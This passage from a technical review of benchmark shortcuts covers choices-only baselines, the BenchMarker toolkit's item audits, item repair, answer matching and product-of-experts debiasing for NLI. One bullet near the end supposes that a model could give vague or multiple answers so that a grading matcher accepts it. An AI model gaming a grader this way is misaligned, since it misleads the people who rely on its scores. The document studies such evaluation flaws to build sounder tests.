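5. Delete or set aside the items that fail this review. Then run the reserved model on the remainder with the essential part missing, and report its score next to chance.
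6. Train a new partial-input classifier on part of the remainder and test it on the rest. Check simple rules as well, such as choosing the longest option, along with the balance of labels and the level of human agreement.
7. Delete the same number of items at random, many times, and compare the effect on rankings and other conclusions. A change that random deletion often produces is no reason to prefer the filtered set.
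8. Publish the flagged items with the names of the filter models, and repeat the check when stronger models appear.

If the reserved model still scores well above chance at step 5, using it as another filter would only repeat the problem with the next model. Reviewers can instead examine the items it answers correctly, and may find that those items need new distractors or a different format.

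## Repairing items and changing the task or the training

Deleting a flawed item also removes whatever it tested from the benchmark. The benchmark's makers can instead rewrite the item, add questions that make its cue useless, or ask for an answer without offering options. People who train models can also try to stop them from learning the cue.

### Finding items to repair

Balepur and colleagues designed the toolkit *BenchMarker* to show what is wrong with an item. It searches the web for each item, checks it for shortcuts, and uses language models to judge it against 19 rules for writing exam questions. Some rules target the cues that test-wise students look for, such as a correct option that is longer than the others. Others require a clear question, plausible distractors and exactly one best answer. Education researchers consider an item unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules.

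The toolkit's results for up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks were (per cent of items):

| Benchmark | Subject | Writers | Two or more rules broken | Solved from the options alone | Flagged as a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | maths | exam writers | 25 | 38 | 21 |
| ARC | school science | exam writers | 43 | 55 | 6 |
| AQuA | algebra | exam writers | 44 | 22 | 20 |
| MMLU | many subjects | exam writers | 64 | 49 | 9 |
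| SuperGPQA | graduate subjects | experts and models | 77 | 27 | 10 |
| OpenBookQA | school science | crowd workers | 90 | 51 | 21 |
| PIQA | practical tasks | crowd workers | 92 | 88 | 20 |
| SocialIQA | social situations | crowd workers | 95 | 52 | 23 |
| CommonsenseQA | common sense | crowd workers | 96 | 14 | 4 |
| QASC | school science | crowd workers | 97 | 13 | 4 |
| TruthfulQA | misconceptions | researchers | 97 | 83 | 6 |
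| HellaSwag | everyday scenes | mostly a model | 100 | 84 | 14 |

The last two columns come from a majority vote of three strong models, and the final column excludes items whose question the models recovered. The paper also reports higher shortcut rates for MMLU (12%) and HellaSwag (31%), which match its figures for GPT-5 alone.

Exam writers' items clearly break fewer rules than crowd workers' items, but the lower rates may consist largely of false alarms. Suppose the judges wrongly report each rule as broken in 5% of the items that follow it, and these errors are independent. The share of flawless items with two or more reported flaws would then be

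1 − 0.95¹⁹ − 19 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 25%,

which is the whole of the SAT's rate. Errors of this size can't explain the rates above 90%.

The judges make many errors. On benchmark items, the best single model agreed with a human annotator on 82% of the labels for writing rules, while a judge that never reported a flaw would have agreed on 74%. Cohen's kappa was 0.53 for writing rules, 0.61 for shortcuts and 0.44 for the web search. On 4,123 existing labels for student exams, the best of the 23 language models reached a kappa of 0.33 for writing rules.

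Most of the shortcuts flagged on AQuA may be lucky guesses. AQuA questions have five options, so the three models' 22% accuracy is close to the 20% expected from guessing. The toolkit still flags nearly all of their correct answers because the models rarely infer the question from a list of numbers.

### Two measures that disagree

Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, ten models that saw the whole item scored 81% on items that strong models could solve from the options alone and 70% on the rest. On items with a flagged shortcut they scored 73%, against 77% on the rest. The two measures point in opposite directions because of the items whose question the strong models recovered. On MMLU, the reported figures imply this breakdown:

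| Result from the options alone | Share of items (%) | Accuracy with the question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, question recovered | 40 | 84 |
| Right, question not recovered (flagged) | 9 | 76 |
| Wrong | 51 | 77 |

Grouping items by choices-only success combines the first two rows, which average 82%, against 77% for the third. The shortcut flag separates the second row, at 76%, from the other two, which average 80%. The recovered items are easy, perhaps because they ask familiar questions, so they raise the average of whichever group contains them. The flagged items are about as hard as those the strong models got wrong without the question.

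Accuracy is lower on flagged items when each benchmark counts equally, but it is 77% on both flagged and unflagged items when each item counts equally. The difference is therefore not a firm result.

Writing flaws have a larger effect. The ten models averaged 75% on items that broke at least two rules and 84% on the others. Removing the badly written items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first, GPT-5 from first to second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.93, compared with 0.99 after removing items at random. But Gemini models judged whether items followed 12 of the 19 rules, including the rule that an item must have a single best answer. A Gemini judge may pass an item for the same reasons that Gemini 2.5 Pro answers it correctly, so someone should repeat the comparison with judges from other developers.

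### Repairing one item

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger repaired their item about an exothermic reaction by replacing the car engine, the only option not found in a kitchen, with a gas stove. This followed a familiar rule for exam writers that the options should be alike in content. The gas stove is still a correct answer, because burning gas also gives off heat. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer chose the correct one. Instead, it picked out the glass bottle, because the other three options heat or preserve things. The item therefore still has a cue, which now happens to point to a wrong answer.

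Balepur, Desai and Rudinger present this as a case study and don't measure how often such repairs work. A single failure is weak evidence, since a random guesser would miss the repaired item three times out of four. A larger trial would also need a control group of unrepaired items. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each item from its options, and researchers repair only the items it got right. Its success rate on those items would fall from 100% to about 50% on a second attempt even without the repairs.

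Rewriting can also add flaws, as it did with MMLU-Pro's machine-written distractors. *BenchMarker* estimates that the share of items with an implausible distractor rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and that the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one item, the answer to a question about the change in an element's atomic number is "zero", but "does not change" is one of the distractors, so a model that picks it loses points for a correct answer.

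Balepur and colleagues also asked three language models to repair TruthfulQA items and told them which flaws the toolkit had found. The share of items that broke two or more rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a flaw the original did not. Some of these new flaws are probably false alarms. Checking an item against the rules with Gemini 2.5 Pro costs 10 to 15 cents, so a benchmark's makers can afford to check every rewrite. A person still has to decide which warnings are right.

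### Several questions for one set of options

Someone has to notice a cue before they can repair the item. Using the same options for several questions also works against unnoticed cues. For example, four questions about chromosome numbers can share the options 23, 45, 46 and 47, with a different correct answer for each question.

Suppose a choices-only model picks the four options with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. It can't tell which question is missing, so these probabilities are the same every time. Each option is correct once, and the expected number of correct answers is

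p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 1,

or one in four. This holds for any model and any cue, as long as the order of the options doesn't reveal which question is missing.

Two questions are enough only when there are two options. With four options and two questions, a model that recognises the two options that can be correct will average 50%, twice the 25% expected by chance.

Anyone who trains a choices-only classifier on such a benchmark has to keep each group of questions in the same half of the data. If three of the chromosome questions are in the training half, the classifier can learn which three answers they used and choose the fourth for the remaining question.

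This method takes a lot of work because every option has to be the right answer to some sensible question. Balepur and Rudinger could pair only about 11% of the existing questions they searched, and each pair shared just two options. Numbers, dates and names are fairly easy to reuse, but explanations are harder. The method also excludes useful distractors such as common falsehoods, which may not be the right answer to any natural question. Finally, four questions about chromosome counts cover less of biology than four unrelated ones.

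### Taking the options away

Answer matching removes the options. As Chandak and colleagues describe it, the model under test sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, this answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. For the question about a normal body cell, with the reference answer "46", a good matcher would decide as follows:

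| Free answer | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "forty-six" | yes | the same number in words |
| "23 pairs" | yes | the same number of chromosomes |
| "23" | no | the count for an egg or sperm cell |
| "somewhere from 45 to 47" | no | a hedge that covers several answers |

A reference answer makes grading much easier. On hard problems from MATH, DeepSeek-V3's verdicts agreed with a rule-based check at a Scott's π of 0.72 without one and 0.98 with one.

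Chandak and colleagues also showed the model each option separately and counted an item as correct only if the model accepted the right option and rejected all the others. Accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43. With accuracies near 50%, that π means the method and the rule-based check agreed on about 72% of the items, so an evaluation can get a model's average nearly right while misgrading more than a quarter of its answers.

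For questions with answers in ordinary language, they graded by hand 800 responses from four leading models to items from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Language models that graded without the reference answer did worse, and over 80% of the strongest one's errors came from accepting wrong answers.

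These results show that a model can compare an answer with a reference as well as a person can. The human graders also had to rely on the references, so the results don't show that the references are correct. Chandak and colleagues included only questions that both graders considered specific enough to have a single answer, so agreement would probably be lower on the rest.

Without options, scores on the GPQA-Diamond subset dropped by more than 20%, and the best model reached about 60%. Some of this drop comes from losing the chance to guess. A model that could answer 60% of the questions without options would score 70% with four options if it guessed at random on the rest. But the ranking of the models also changed, which would not happen if they had only lost the same chance to guess.

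In an evaluation of 17 models, the method cost about the same as multiple choice or less, because the savings from shorter free answers offset the cost of the matcher. Models tend to write longer responses when they see options, because they often solve the problem first and then try to match their result to one of the options.

Answer matching has its own ways of failing:

- A model might give a vague answer, or several answers at once, in the hope that the matcher accepts it. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, and they suggest reporting a multiple-choice score as well, so that a high score under matching alone arouses suspicion.
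- A question may have several correct answers that differ in meaning, and the matcher will reject any that the reference omits.
- Comparing two answers can be harder than checking one. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, it is easier to look for the loop than to decide whether two networks have the same structure.
- Translations and summaries have too many good versions for one reference.

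Removing the answer options makes a choices-only model impossible, but other partial-input models remain possible. In visual question answering, for example, question-only models could guess that a banana is yellow without a list of options. A benchmark with free-form answers therefore still needs a baseline for each essential part of its input.

### Training a model to ignore the cue

An NLI item has no list of options to remove or rewrite, since the three labels are always the same. Debiased training leaves the items as they are and changes what a model learns from them. In the product-of-experts method, researchers first train a hypothesis-only model and then stop updating it. While the main model trains on whole items, they add the two models' log-probabilities for each label y:

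log p(y) = log p_main(y | premise, hypothesis) + log p_hyp(y | hypothesis) + constant.

The constant makes the three combined probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts only the main model, to reduce the loss −log p(correct label). At test time, the main model predicts the label without the hypothesis-only model.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "no", and the hypothesis-only model gives contradiction a probability of 90% and the other two labels 5% each. The main model has just started training and gives each label one third, so the combined probabilities are also 90%, 5% and 5%. The table shows the effect on two such items. The "push" is the size of the gradient on the correct label's score, or 1 minus that label's probability.

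| Correct label | Loss, main model alone | Loss, combined | Push, main model alone | Push, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contradiction | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| entailment | 1.10 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The main model learns little from examples where the cue is right, because the hypothesis-only model already predicts the label. Examples where the cue is wrong strongly push the main model to use the premise.

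The idea dates from about 2019, when Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer used ensembles of this kind to avoid known biases. At about the same time, other researchers tried adversarial training, in which they attached a hypothesis-only classifier to the main model's representation of the hypothesis and trained the representation to make that classifier fail. As with any partial-input baseline, the classifier's failure did not prove that the cue was gone.

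A recent test of debiased training shows how hard such results can be to interpret. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA-small on SNLI with and without debiasing:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with the hypothesis-only model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.30 | 49.85 |
| Debiased | 89.10 | 45.00 |

Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, or about 20 of the 9,824 test items, a drop too small to distinguish from chance, while agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell by nearly 5 points.

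Mathew weights each item's loss by roughly 1/c^1.5, where c is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to any label. Despite the study's title, this method does not multiply the two models' probabilities. In the example above, c is 0.9 for both items, so both get the same low weight. The product of experts would have emphasised the second item, where the cue fails.

Mathew also reports conflicting accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. Two models with accuracies a and b must both be right on at least a + b − 1 of the items. If the hypothesis-only model scored 57.7% and the debiased model 89.1%, they would agree on at least 46.8% of the items, so the reported agreement of 45.0% would be impossible. The 45.8% figure is consistent with the results, and a perfect model would then agree with the hypothesis-only model 45.8% of the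 time, close to the debiased model's 45.0%. But Nguyen and Román Jaimes both scored above 60% with hypothesis-only versions of the same architecture. A model that scores only 45.8% has missed many of SNLI's cues, and weights based on it can't discourage the main model from using those cues.

Even a well-executed product of experts can remove legitimate knowledge. A good hypothesis-only model would confidently reject "The boy is older than his biological mother", so the main model would learn little from that item and might get a similar one wrong at test time. The method also can't detect cues that depend on part of the premise, such as the word "camera" in Feng and colleagues' example.

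Elazar and colleagues' alternative is to add pairs with random premises to the training data. This doesn't require a model of the cue, but it may only teach a model to recognise unrelated sentences. Testing both methods on carefully edited premises, like those Srikanth and Rudinger wrote, would show whether either one makes a model better at using the premise.
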